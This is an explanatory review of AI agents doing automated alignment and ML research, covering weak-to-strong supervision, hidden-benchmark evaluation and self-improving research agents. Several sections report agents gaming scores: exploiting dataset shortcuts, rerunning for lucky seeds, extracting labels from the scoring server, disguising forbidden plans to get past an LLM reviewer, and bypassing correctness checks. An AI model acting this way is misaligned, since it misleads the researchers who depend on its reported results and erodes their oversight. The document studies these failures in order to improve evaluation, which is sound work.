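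The ranking is less certain because two runs of the same model differed by about 54 steps after a day, or 8% of the gap, and Prime Intellect usually continued only the best of three or more runs. A difference of a few percentage points between models is therefore weak evidence that one is better, but Fable 5's lead is much larger.

### What a human record cannot separate

The human record lets us convert small gains into human effort. At METR's rate, a 1.5% speedup represents about 24 hours of work by an experienced contributor. An agent that starts from the record also can't impress merely by applying textbook methods, because people have already found most of the easy gains.

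Comparing an agent's result with human records does not reveal where the agent's idea came from. METR ran into this problem in trial runs that started from a November 2024 record. Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named one from a later record. GPT-5.5 made changes very similar to three later records without mentioning any of them, and METR could not establish whether it had remembered them. Starting from the newest record prevents this kind of recall, but the model may still draw on relevant papers that no contestant has used yet. The source of the ideas is unclear for this reason even in Fable 5's result. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the 153 runs, and every winning ingredient resembled something in the literature. Most human records before 2025 were also based on imported or adapted ideas, so a lack of novelty doesn't by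 itself show that agents are worse than people.

The contributions of people and agents are also hard to separate. Prime Intellect's staff intervened about 100 times in the May experiment, mostly to check progress but sometimes to enforce the rules or steer an agent away from a method it was stuck on. Some recent contestants have used language models, so the human record increasingly includes AI assistance. METR's horizon covers only agents working alone, and may miss most of their value if they are more useful as assistants. An experiment in which contributors work with and without AI help could measure that value, and METR considers such an experiment very informative but difficult to organise.

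## Whether discovered methods work on new data and in production

A faster speedrun record is evidence about one small model trained on one dataset. Researchers have to test an agent's method in a new setting to learn whether it works there. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with methods its agents had found for an AI safety problem. The agents scored almost perfectly on their own task, and their best method also worked on two other tasks. But a different method produced no measurable improvement when Anthropic tried it on a commercial model.

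### Learning from a weaker teacher

People train today's chatbots partly by rating their answers. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked whether this could still work for models much more capable than their raters, who would often be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one. They had no such model, so they used a small language model in place of the person and a larger one in place of the more capable model. The small model, the weak teacher, labelled a set of examples, getting some wrong. The researchers then fine-tuned the larger model, the strong student, on those labels.

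The student might simply learn to copy the teacher, mistakes included. But it may already know more about the task than the teacher does, and then even faulty labels can be enough to bring that knowledge out. The usual measure of success is performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher).

The ceiling is the accuracy of the strong model when researchers train it on the correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right on 60% of the test examples and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 65% with the teacher's labels has recovered 5 of the 20 points, so its PGR is 0.25. A PGR of 0 means the student is exactly as accurate as its teacher, and 1 means the teacher's faulty labels worked as well as correct ones. A student that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR.

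Dividing by the gap magnifies noise. In this example, a one-point change in accuracy changes PGR by 0.05. On a test of 2,000 items, the standard error of the student's accuracy is about one point, so two methods whose PGRs differ by 0.05 may be equally good.

When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on standard language tasks. An extra training term that let the stronger model confidently disagree with the weaker one raised this to nearly 80%. When predicting which of two chatbot responses people would prefer, the stronger models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

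Supervising a large model with a small one is probably easier than the real problem of supervising a superhuman model with people, for two reasons that Burns and colleagues point out. A future model will have been trained on a great deal of text about how people think, so it may copy human mistakes more easily than today's student models copy a small model's mistakes. Today's students have also been trained on plenty of text by people who can do these tasks well, whereas nobody has written examples of work beyond human ability.

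### Nine agents and two researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, both small enough that each training run took less than two hours. Wen and colleagues prepared three datasets, each with one test set from the same source as the training data and one out-of-distribution test set.

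| Dataset | What the model must judge | Training data and first test | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Which of two responses people prefer | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Mathematics | Whether a solution is correct | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K | Problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions |
| Code | Whether a program is correct | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

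In the main experiment, the agents worked only on the chat dataset. Agents had found ways to score well on mathematics and code without using the teacher's labels or the student's knowledge, so Wen and colleagues kept those two datasets for later tests.

Each agent worked in its own sandbox with code for training models and working versions of several published methods. The agents could post findings to a shared forum and exchange code. Wen and colleagues removed all the correct training and test labels from the agents' machines. To score a method, an agent sent predictions to a remote server, which returned the PGR. There was no limit on the number of submissions.

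Each agent also received a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data or using tools that examine a model's internal workings. Without separate directions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and performed worse, with a best PGR a little under three times that of the human researchers. Agents given detailed instructions to follow a fixed sequence of steps also did worse than agents that could first run a quick, inexpensive experiment to see whether an idea was worth pursuing.

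When given separate research directions, the nine agents reached a PGR of 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of computation and model fees. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. If the teacher and ceiling were at 60% and 80%, as in the earlier example, the students would have accuracies of 79.4% with the agents' method and 64.6% with the researchers' best one.

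The human result is similar to what Burns and colleagues found on chat preference, so the researchers don't seem to have done an unusually poor job. The comparison is still limited. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents started with code for those methods and could also invent new ones. The two researchers also spent less time, about 112 hours if they worked eight-hour days, which is a seventh of the agents' total. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, accordingly list the study as an improvement over a "bounded human comparison".

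One of the agents' simpler methods, which had a PGR of 0.68, suggests that the researchers had missed some easy gains. It trains the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher is most confident, then on all the examples at half the learning rate. This is a small extension of training on confident labels, one of the four methods the researchers had tuned, so they might well have found it themselves with a few more weeks.

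The server also compared every submission from the agents with the correct answers, which somebody supervising a model beyond human ability would not have. EleutherAI, a research group that studied the problem with the same small Qwen model as teacher, found that results varied strongly between datasets and that none of its changes to the training consistently helped. It concluded that people would still need a more reliable check than ordinary human supervision to know whether a student had learned the right thing. Burns and colleagues also consulted the correct labels many times while developing their methods, but they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of that process. The 0.97 result therefore shows how well agents can search when a server marks their submissions. The methods' usefulness without such a server depends on whether they transfer.

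### How the EM posterior works

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. They later tried one of these in production, the EM posterior, which scored 0.78. Expectation-maximisation (EM) is a standard technique that alternates between estimating unknown quantities, here the correct labels, and refitting a model to those estimates.

1. Before any fine-tuning, ask the strong model which of the two responses is better. Repeat the question in several wordings and with the responses in both orders, and record how strongly the model leans towards one response each time. These leanings give a first estimate of the correct label.
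2. For each example, note how confident the teacher is, how strongly the strong model leans on average, how much its leaning varies, and whether the two models agree.
3. Use these four features to estimate how often the teacher makes mistakes on examples of that kind. This needs no correct labels, because the method looks for the error rates that make the teacher's actual labels most probable.
4. Combine the strong model's leaning with the teacher's label, giving the teacher less weight where it is often wrong. The result is a probability for each possible label.
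5. Fine-tune the student on these probabilities. Its predictions should now be better than the leanings from step 1, so use them to re-estimate the teacher's error rates and then the labels. Do this twice.

Step 4 is an application of Bayes' rule. Suppose the strong model's leanings imply a 70% chance that response A is better, but the teacher chose B. Suppose also that on examples like this one, the teacher chooses B 60% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is better. Then

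P(A is better) = (0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.61,

and the method overrules the teacher. If the teacher were more reliable here, with figures of 90% and 10%, the probability would be 0.21 and the teacher's label would stand.

### New examples, new tasks and a new model

Researchers can test a method in settings that differ to varying degrees from the one where an agent found it, and each kind of test can expose a different weakness.

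| Test | What changes | What a fall in performance would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| New test split from the same source | The individual examples | The method memorised its training examples |
| New test split from another source or a harder range | The examples and their origin | It relied on quirks of one source |
| New dataset | The task | It relied on features of the original task |
| Production setting | The model, the data and the training system | It relied on the small models or the simple set-up used in the search |

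The PGR of 0.97 covers both kinds of test split, since the server scored predictions on new examples from HelpSteer and on examples from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. The method works on chat responses that weren't used to train the student. But the agents saw those scores throughout the search and used them to choose their next experiments, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge made the test set essentially a validation set. Some of the 0.97 is probably luck, as with any test scored repeatedly. The complexity of the agents' code rose early on and then levelled off while the PGR kept rising, which is a mildly reassuring sign that the later gains didn't come from adding special cases.

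As a stricter test, Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods to mathematics and code. They allowed themselves to adjust numerical settings for the new data but not to add or remove parts of a method. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's shorter account of the study, reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where the human baseline was about half that. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's answers before any fine-tuning, which were much poorer for code than for mathematics.

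The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics, which luck on the chat test can't explain, so at least part of it is evidently useful beyond chat. The evidence for the agents' methods as a group is weaker, because it covers only two methods and two datasets, all with the same pair of models.

The production trial changed much more at once. Wen and colleagues applied the EM posterior to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. The best of several configurations gained 0.5 points on a held-out evaluation (on the evaluation's own scale, not PGR), which was within the noise. Selecting the best configuration may also have slightly inflated that gain.

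Wen and colleagues trace the failure to the first step of the method, where the strong model's leanings on production data were too weak to correct the teacher. If the leaning in the earlier example had been 52% instead of 70%, the probability for A would have been 0.42, and the teacher's wrong label would not have been corrected. When most leanings are that weak, training on the corrected labels is almost the same as training on the originals. They suspect they asked the question badly by making the model choose between A and B in a single token. Letting it reason first might have produced stronger leanings, but they didn't try this.

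Accounts of the trial differ on which method failed. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* accordingly describes a winning method whose effect vanished in production. But the technical report names the EM posterior, which scored 0.78, well below the best score. The method that did so well on mathematics may never have been tried in production. The trial is therefore good evidence that a high score on small models doesn't guarantee a gain on a large one, but weak evidence about how often such methods fail.

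A method could also require too much computation to use in production. The agents' method with a PGR of 0.93 combines the predictions of 16 separately trained models, each of which is run on every pair of responses in both orders. Each judgement therefore takes 32 model runs, which is manageable in a small experiment but might be too many for a commercial system.

### The same problem in other searches

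Other agents' findings have failed at each of these distances. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), an agent running Kimi K3 searched for a formula to fit some data. After 7.3 minutes it had one that explained 96% of the variation in its development data and 59% in hidden data from outside the development data's range. The agent kept optimising the development score and ended with a different formula that did worse on the hidden data. It could not tell from the development score that it had moved away from its best result.

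*cua-speedrun* (2026) describes a coding agent that searched for a way to estimate a model's score on 107 computer tasks from the model's results on 32 of them. As the agent tried 34 methods, the error on the six models available to it fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, but the error on a seventh, hidden model rose from 3.90 to 4.00. With only six models to learn from, the agent could fit their peculiarities almost perfectly without improving its estimates for a seventh.

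A finding can even reverse at a larger scale. The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) worked first on a small image classifier with ten kinds of picture, then on one about four times larger with a hundred kinds. Switching off mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training images, improved the small classifier by 0.68 percentage points, but switching it on improved the large one by 0.77. The agent carried its old settings over without comment and rechecked them only after a person prompted it. A simple remedy is to record the model and dataset used to test each finding, and to repeat the most important tests whenever either changes.

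Another option is to run the whole search at production scale, as Amazon did in a twelve-week experiment with book recommendations (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *AutoResearch at Production Scale*). In one of the experiment's two systems, agents tried to improve the chance that a customer's next purchase would be among six recommended books. Engineers had reached 3.79% after four weeks of manual work. The agents reached 6.90% on the best of 11 evaluation dates (1.82 times the engineers' result) and averaged 6.18% across all 11 (1.63 times). In the other system, which sorts books into a hierarchy of similar titles, the team repeated the main early findings on a larger dataset before building on them.

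These gains have already held up under the change of scale that may have caused the EM posterior to fail. But each experiment on the recommendation system took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs, so the agents completed only about 60. The results also come from records of past purchases. Chandran and colleagues had not yet confirmed that they carry over to live customers, though online trials were under way.

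### Scoring well without solving the problem

Wen and colleagues also found agents raising their scores in ways unrelated to learning from a weak teacher. They describe four kinds of gaming, none of which they had predicted.

Some agents exploited patterns in the data. In the mathematics dataset, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so an agent could judge a solution by whether it gave that answer. In the code dataset, an agent grouped the programs by which language model had probably written them and worked out which groups were more often correct. Wen and colleagues had tried to prevent such shortcuts by using programs from many models and balancing correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty.

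Other agents wrote tests for the programs and ran them. This is a sensible way to find out whether a program works, but it counts as gaming here because the experiment was about how much a student can learn from a weak teacher, and running the program makes both unnecessary.

Agents also exploited the unlimited scoring. Some tried many seeds, kept the model that happened to score best, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process. Agents also changed one answer at a time to extract from the server the correct labels for the five examples they were least certain about.

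Using labels to correct five wrong answers on a 2,000-item test adds only a quarter of a percentage point to accuracy, or about 0.01 of PGR if the gap is 20 points. Choosing lucky seeds could add more, because each generation builds on the last. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the gamed entries, so they shouldn't account for the reported results.

The out-of-distribution tests did not expose the shortcuts on mathematics and code, because such a test reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working on the new data. Moving from DAPO problems to AIME problems changes the questions, but the most common answer is still usually correct. Moving from easy to hard programming problems doesn't stop an agent from recognising which model wrote a program, and running the program works at any difficulty. Similarly, if the leaf laboratory tested its classifier on photographs from a distant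 farm that also used white benches for diseased leaves, the accuracy would stay high and the laboratory would wrongly conclude that the classifier recognises disease.

Changing the task is more likely to expose these tricks, since chat responses have no most common answer to count and no code to run. A person who reads the method can also spot them easily, because it doesn't use the teacher's labels. Wen and colleagues recommend that agents work with several datasets during the search and that researchers then test the methods on new ones. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) followed this advice in August in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by having agents optimise several benchmarks and keeping another hidden from them.

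Limiting submissions helped very little. Wen and colleagues found that a cap suppressed the gaming only at about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and the same tricks reappeared. The data shortcuts and the program tests need few scores or none, so a cap would not be expected to stop them. Choosing seeds and extracting labels do need scores, but a cap low enough to stop them would leave little room for legitimate hill-climbing.

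Amazon's agents found a similar trick even though they couldn't alter the scoring program. The main score for the book hierarchy measured how similar the books in each group were. An agent raised this score by creating more and smaller groups, until many groups at the deeper levels contained a single book and the hierarchy was useless for browsing. The team restricted the number of levels and added a measure of usability, but in 15 runs no version met all three of the team's criteria.

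### Whether evaluation is now the bottleneck

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. They see the scarce skill as choosing scores, data and models that agents can optimise without overfitting. Anthropic says only that this shift could happen.

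Their experiment gives the claim some support. An hour of an agent's work cost about $22, and several ideas succeeded that the researchers had expected to fail. Checking and understanding the agents' methods took the researchers much less time than inventing them would have. Predicting how agents would game the score was much harder, and each time the researchers corrected the environment, the agents found a new trick that they had not expected.

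But Anthropic chose this problem because it has a single, objective score, and says that most alignment problems are far less tidy. The production trial also supports the claim poorly, because the evaluation successfully showed that the method gave no improvement, and the researchers lacked a version that worked on the larger model. Better evaluation during the search might still have helped, since testing each idea on several models would probably have favoured methods that transfer.

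In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute agree that evaluation is the hard part but reach a more pessimistic conclusion. In work like the April study, people still have to judge how far a result extends beyond the experiment and whether the agents improved the metric without improving what it is meant to measure. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people often misjudge such questions in systematic ways. Training agents to satisfy human reviewers would leave mainly the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. In most sciences, later experiments correct such errors, but an error about whether a powerful AI system is safe might be discovered only after its release.

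Wen and colleagues hope that a general solution to the weak-to-strong problem would help here, because it could train agents to judge work that people can't score reliably. But the difficulty that EleutherAI raised remains, because confirming that the training had succeeded would require a trustworthy way to check the agents' judgements on that same work. Success on tasks with known answers makes the approach more plausible but can't show that the agents judge this harder work correctly.

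Kirgis and colleagues provide evidence that ideas and judgement are also still bottlenecks, at least in open-ended research. For each of two unpublished machine-learning papers, they gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the paper's central question, six days, $3,000 for model fees, and computing time. The agents did all the engineering without help. The papers' original authors reviewed the results as they would conference submissions and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

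During the work, the two agents obtained dozens of automated reviews, which raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their papers instead of changing the research design, so better evaluations alone would probably not have fixed either paper. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of the fee budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol, working on one of the questions in a different harness, showed nearly all the same weaknesses. Two papers are a small sample, and the human reviewers knew that an AI had written them, which may have made their reviews harsher.

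## Searching on several benchmarks while another stays hidden

The shortcuts that agents found in Anthropic's April study were specific to particular datasets. Chen and colleagues (August 2026) therefore had agents try to improve on several benchmarks at once, with different questions and formats, and kept another benchmark hidden for a later check.

### Ten alignment failures

The agents had to find training methods that correct alignment failures, in which a model behaves differently from what people intend. Examples include sycophancy, where a model abandons a true statement because the user disagrees, and prompt injection, where it obeys an instruction hidden in a document or web page. Chen and colleagues chose ten such failures and, for each one, a small open model with plenty of room to improve. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours.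 They shared a forum and a leaderboard, and each method they proposed had about 30 minutes of training time on one GPU.

For each failure, the agents optimised scores on three to five visible benchmarks, while another stayed hidden. They knew the names of the visible benchmarks and what each measured, but not the test questions. The hidden benchmark tested the same failure in a different setting. For prompt injection, the visible benchmarks used ordinary text tasks, while the hidden one gave the model tools and placed the malicious instructions in the tools' output.

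### A score that rewards even improvement

On each benchmark, the score is the closed fraction. It works like the April study's PGR, but measures progress from the original model towards a perfect score:

closed fraction = (trained model − original model) / (perfect score − original model).

For example, raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap if a perfect score is 1.

The agents optimised the geometric mean of these fractions, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. Suppose a method's closed fractions on three benchmarks are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1. Its score is

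(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.064^(1/3) = 0.40,

whereas the ordinary arithmetic mean would be 0.57. A method that closes half the gap on all three benchmarks scores 0.50 under either rule. The arithmetic mean would rank the uneven method first, and the geometric mean ranks the even one first. It also gives the agent a reason to work on its weakest benchmark. Raising the 0.1 to 0.2 lifts the score from 0.40 to 0.50, but raising one of the 0.8s to 0.9 lifts it only to 0.42. If any benchmark fails to improve, the whole score is zero.

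That last rule is too strict when there are many things to improve. In two week-long runs on larger models, Chen and colleagues scored ten kinds of misbehaviour at once, and the untrained models already did well on most of them. They therefore took the geometric mean of the improvements, leaving out any kind that didn't improve, and multiplied it by the share of the ten that did. If five of the ten improve by 0.4 each, the score is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

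### Safeguards around the score

Agents submitted their trained weights to a separate evaluator instead of scoring the models themselves. The evaluator returned only overall figures. The hidden data was stored under another user account, and the operating system prevented the agents from reading it.

Before any training, an LLM judge read the method's code. It rejected methods that used benchmark data, and methods whose training examples came from the agent or any larger model. Without the second rule, an agent could have succeeded by getting the small model to imitate Claude. Approval applied only to the exact code the judge had read, so any edit required a new approval.

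The agent also had to write a short paper describing the method, its training data and the reasons it might work. A second judge checked that the description matched the code. The system then froze the text before the agent saw any result, so the agent could not invent a justification afterwards.

Finally, the evaluator checked whether the trained model had lost general ability, using tests of knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following. It disqualified a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any test lay entirely below the original model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, this check misses drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Anthropic's summary that the fixes worked without degrading capabilities is therefore too strong. In a blog post, Chen and colleagues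 more accurately describe the methods as "largely preserving general capability".

A model can look safer on almost any safety test by refusing more requests, so the week-long runs also checked whether models refused harmless ones. On the 32-billion-weight model, the best submission that passed every check scored 21.6%. Another scored 48.0%, but the evaluator rejected it because the model refused too many harmless requests. Excessive refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections in that run.

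### Gains on the visible and hidden benchmarks

In the main study, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on the visible benchmarks.

| Alignment failure | Gap closed | What the hidden benchmark changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward gaming by the model | 96% | Choices in text adventure games |
| Deception | 82% | New incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection | 79% | A model using tools |
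| Jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to help with harmful requests) | 67% | An unseen kind of trick |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | 57% | A different privacy law |
| Power seeking | 41% | Unseen games from a visible benchmark |
| Hallucination (claims that a source does not support) | 40% | Checking summaries |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
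| Sycophancy | 26% | A new dataset with repeated pressure from the user |

For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. This is good evidence that the methods work beyond the tests the agents optimised for, although some hidden benchmarks were more similar to the visible ones than others. For power seeking and privacy, Chen and colleagues hid part of a benchmark and had the agents optimise for other parts of it.

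The gains on the hidden benchmarks also persisted when Chen and colleagues applied the methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times the size of the originals. The largest of these models had about 14 billion weights, far fewer than a commercial frontier model.

A further check used Petri, an open-source auditing tool. One language model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test for one, three or five turns, trying to provoke a particular failure. A judge then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. The trained models scored better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length.

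Moderately good methods achieved most of the improvement in the audits. On prompt injection, the score fell from 8.7 for the untrained model to 2.5 for a method from the middle of the leaderboard and 2.1 for the winner. On deception, it fell from 7.5 for the untrained model to 5.4 for the mid-leaderboard method and 5.7 for the winner. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two failures, so they could not tell whether further optimisation had stopped helping or was still helping slowly.

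### Optimising only one benchmark

To test whether the variety of benchmarks mattered, Chen and colleagues had one team work on prompt injection with a single visible benchmark. Its winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2.0% of the gap on one of the other two benchmarks in the usual set and made the model worse on the second (−11.9%).

The same method closed 69.4% of the gap on the usual hidden benchmark. With only that check, it would have looked general, even though it failed on two of three unseen benchmarks. A single hidden benchmark can share the weakness that the agent exploited, so passing several is much stronger evidence of generalisation.

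A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave a similar result. Each of three teams of eight agents optimised a different benchmark, and the median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on the three benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues tested each team's winning method on three benchmarks it had never seen, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. Optimising one benchmark therefore did not produce a general improvement for either of the two failures they tried. They did not repeat the comparison for the other eight failures.

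### When a hidden benchmark stops being a test

Researchers use a validation set to choose between methods and a test set to measure the method they have chosen. The difference is in how they use the data, so a benchmark can change from one to the other.

Chen and colleagues first used the hidden benchmark to score the method at the top of each leaderboard. This was a proper test, because the benchmark had played no part in the ranking. They then compared the leading methods on it and took the best one forward to the audits and the larger models. The benchmark served as a validation set for that choice, so the chosen method's score on it is probably a little too high.

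The effect is probably small. With about 200 test examples, the average for these benchmarks, the best of three equally good methods would look about 3 points better than it is. That is too little to explain large gains, but it could matter when comparing two similar methods.

The chosen methods also did at least as well as the untrained models when Chen and colleagues audited the larger models. This audit is a more independent test than the larger models' results on the hidden benchmark, because nobody used the audit scores to choose a method. The larger models were new, but the hidden benchmark had already influenced the choice of method.

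An audit loses this advantage once an agent optimises for it. The agent that trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 was trying to raise the model's audit score, and it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The two figures are close, but it would take a new audit to show that the models are similarly safe in situations the agent did not optimise for.

### Cheating and the comparison with researchers

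After the main runs, Chen and colleagues used LLM judges to search the run logs behind all 1,601 proposed methods. The judges confirmed cheating attempts in 39 of them, or 2.4%:

- 26 reran an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score.
- 10 created training data that imitated a benchmark's format.
- 8 tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer by disguising it.

These add up to 44 because some attempts belong to more than one category. Only one attempt, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well, reached the top three on a leaderboard, and none became a reported method. The count includes attempts that the safeguards blocked, but not any cheating that the judges missed. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

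The study also compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who had worked in the field for 2.5 years on average. The researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures and had up to eight hours for each idea. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

The researchers submitted written proposals and could not revise them after seeing a score, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and kept the best. This difference is especially important because a proposal scored zero if even one benchmark failed to improve or if the model lost too much general ability. An agent that scored zero could find the problem and try again. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero.

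Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%. But the agents' figure averages the best method from each of several runs, while the researchers' figure averages all their ideas. Anthropic puts the agents' best method only 20% ahead of the best human idea. Chen and colleagues also do not treat this as a direct comparison between agents and researchers. They suggest that people could choose the benchmarks, let agents search for promising methods, and then refine what the agents find.

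### Selecting better research agents

Researchers can also use hidden scores to choose between research agents. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system in which one agent repeatedly rewrites the harness of another. Each new version works on tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and harness engineering, with a fixed budget for each task. It sees a public score while it works, then submits one solution, which the evaluator scores on private data. The new version replaces the current one only if its average private score is higher.

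In eight days the system proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. The average private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent the company's engineers developed over two years. Across three such runs, about a quarter of the scored rewrites that were rejected beat the current version's public score. Selection on public scores would have favoured these rewrites even though they did no better on the private data.

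After 99 proposals, the private scores had become a validation set because they had been used for selection. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the agents on four outside benchmarks that had not been used this way.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Engineers' agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (algorithm contests) | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-bench (average percentile) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
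| FML-Bench (improvement in machine-learning research code) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecast skill) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent beat the starting agent on all four. Its lead over the engineers' agent was clear on ALE-Bench but small enough to be due to chance on MLE-bench and FML-Bench. These three benchmarks contain new tasks of a familiar kind. Weather forecasting was a new kind of task, and the final agent made almost the same large gain in all three runs, while the engineers' agent's results varied widely. The final agent's result is encouraging evidence of transfer, but it comes from only one forecasting task.

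Srikanth and colleagues measured gaming on another unfamiliar kind of task, writing GPU kernels, small programs that carry out one calculation on a graphics chip. The agents saw how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train three kinds of model, which gave 38 combinations of kernel and training program. A combination counted as gaming if the kernel was more than 2% faster by itself but, in training, crashed or lost over half of that gain. For example, a kernel that was 40% faster by itself and 10% faster in training would count.

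The gaming rate fell from 55% (21 combinations) for the starting agent to 32% (12 combinations) for the final one. The engineers' agent had a rate of 39% (15 combinations), so the final agent's lead over it could easily be luck. The rate also doesn't measure intent, because an honest optimisation that doesn't transfer counts as gaming. An agent that finds fewer speedups of any kind also has fewer chances to be counted as gaming.

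The cause of the fall is also unclear. The final agent's prompts include a reminder that private data will decide the score and that general solutions are preferable, which may have helped. Another new feature, a penalty for suspiciously high scores, never changed which solution the agent submitted. The rewritten harness also repaired a scoring script that marked every test case as failed whenever one crashed. This repair was useful, but an agent that can alter a scoring script could also weaken it.

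### Evaluators that change during the search

An agent can eventually learn the weaknesses of even a varied set of benchmarks if the set never changes. *Let the Abyss Stare Back* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that creates new tests during the search. One agent suggests a method, and a second looks for a fair test that the method fails. A third component explains the failure and suggests a small correction. The new tests must preserve the meaning of the task. For example, if the task is to recognise circles, a test may change the background but must keep the circle recognisable.

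Li and colleagues tried the system on a problem much like the leaf example. A classifier had to recognise shapes, but in the training images the background usually revealed the answer. The agent could change only the loss function, the formula that measures errors during training. One standard loss scored 94.6% on a fixed validation set and 36.5% on the harder tests that the system had created. The loss that the search finally selected scored 93.8% and 54.4%. Choosing between the two by validation score alone would have favoured the standard loss. However, the caption describes these results as "predicted", so it is unclear whether they are measurements.

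The selected loss did slightly better than the most common loss in all 13 comparisons on standard image datasets. The improvement was below one percentage point in 12 of them, and each comparison apparently used a single seed. A small real gain is plausible because the selected loss did better every time. But Li and colleagues did not run a matching search with a fixed evaluator, so we can't tell from this experiment whether changing the tests led to a better result.

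*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) takes a similar approach, with evaluators that evolve alongside the agents they score. The scoring rule can change only between stages of the search. The resulting coding agents beat a comparison system on both coding benchmarks, where correct answers were available as a check. The approach is also meant for papers and mathematical proofs, which a fixed benchmark can't score directly. There, a rising score could mean that the agents have improved or that the evaluator has become more lenient. To tell the difference, researchers need a fixed final test that neither the agents nor the evaluator can influence.

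## Cheating observed in research runs

Researchers measure how often agents cheat by leaving shortcuts available and recording the runs in which agents take them. The measured rates range from under 1% to nearly 80%, depending on the model, the task, the wording of the instructions and what each study counts as cheating.

### Early cases

People noticed the first cases while checking results that looked odd or too good. In 2024, when one of The AI Scientist's experiments ran past its time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In February 2025 Sakana AI, the company behind that system, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that it said wrote GPU kernels up to 100 times faster than standard ones. Outside users soon found kernels that were slower than claimed or wrong. The agent had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code that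 let it avoid the correctness check.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which improves programs for solving mathematical problems, exploited checkers that used approximate arithmetic and accepted solutions that were not quite valid. The mathematicians working with it switched to stricter checkers, which gave credit only for results the checkers could prove. These cases show that agents game scores during research, but not how often, because nobody had counted the runs without gaming.

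### PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a realistic AI research task and audited the results for rule-breaking. The task is post-training, which turns a base model, trained only to continue text, into one that follows instructions. The agent gets a base model, a benchmark on which to improve it, and ten hours on one H100 chip. It has internet access but no starter code or training data. Four small base models and seven benchmarks give 28 combinations. The benchmarks cover school and competition mathematics, science questions, programming, creative writing, health advice and function calling, where a model must write a correctly formatted request to a software tool.

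Agents may not train on the test questions, change the evaluation code or fine-tune any model except the one they received. An LLM judge reads each run's code and data, and a run that breaks the rules gets the untrained model's score.

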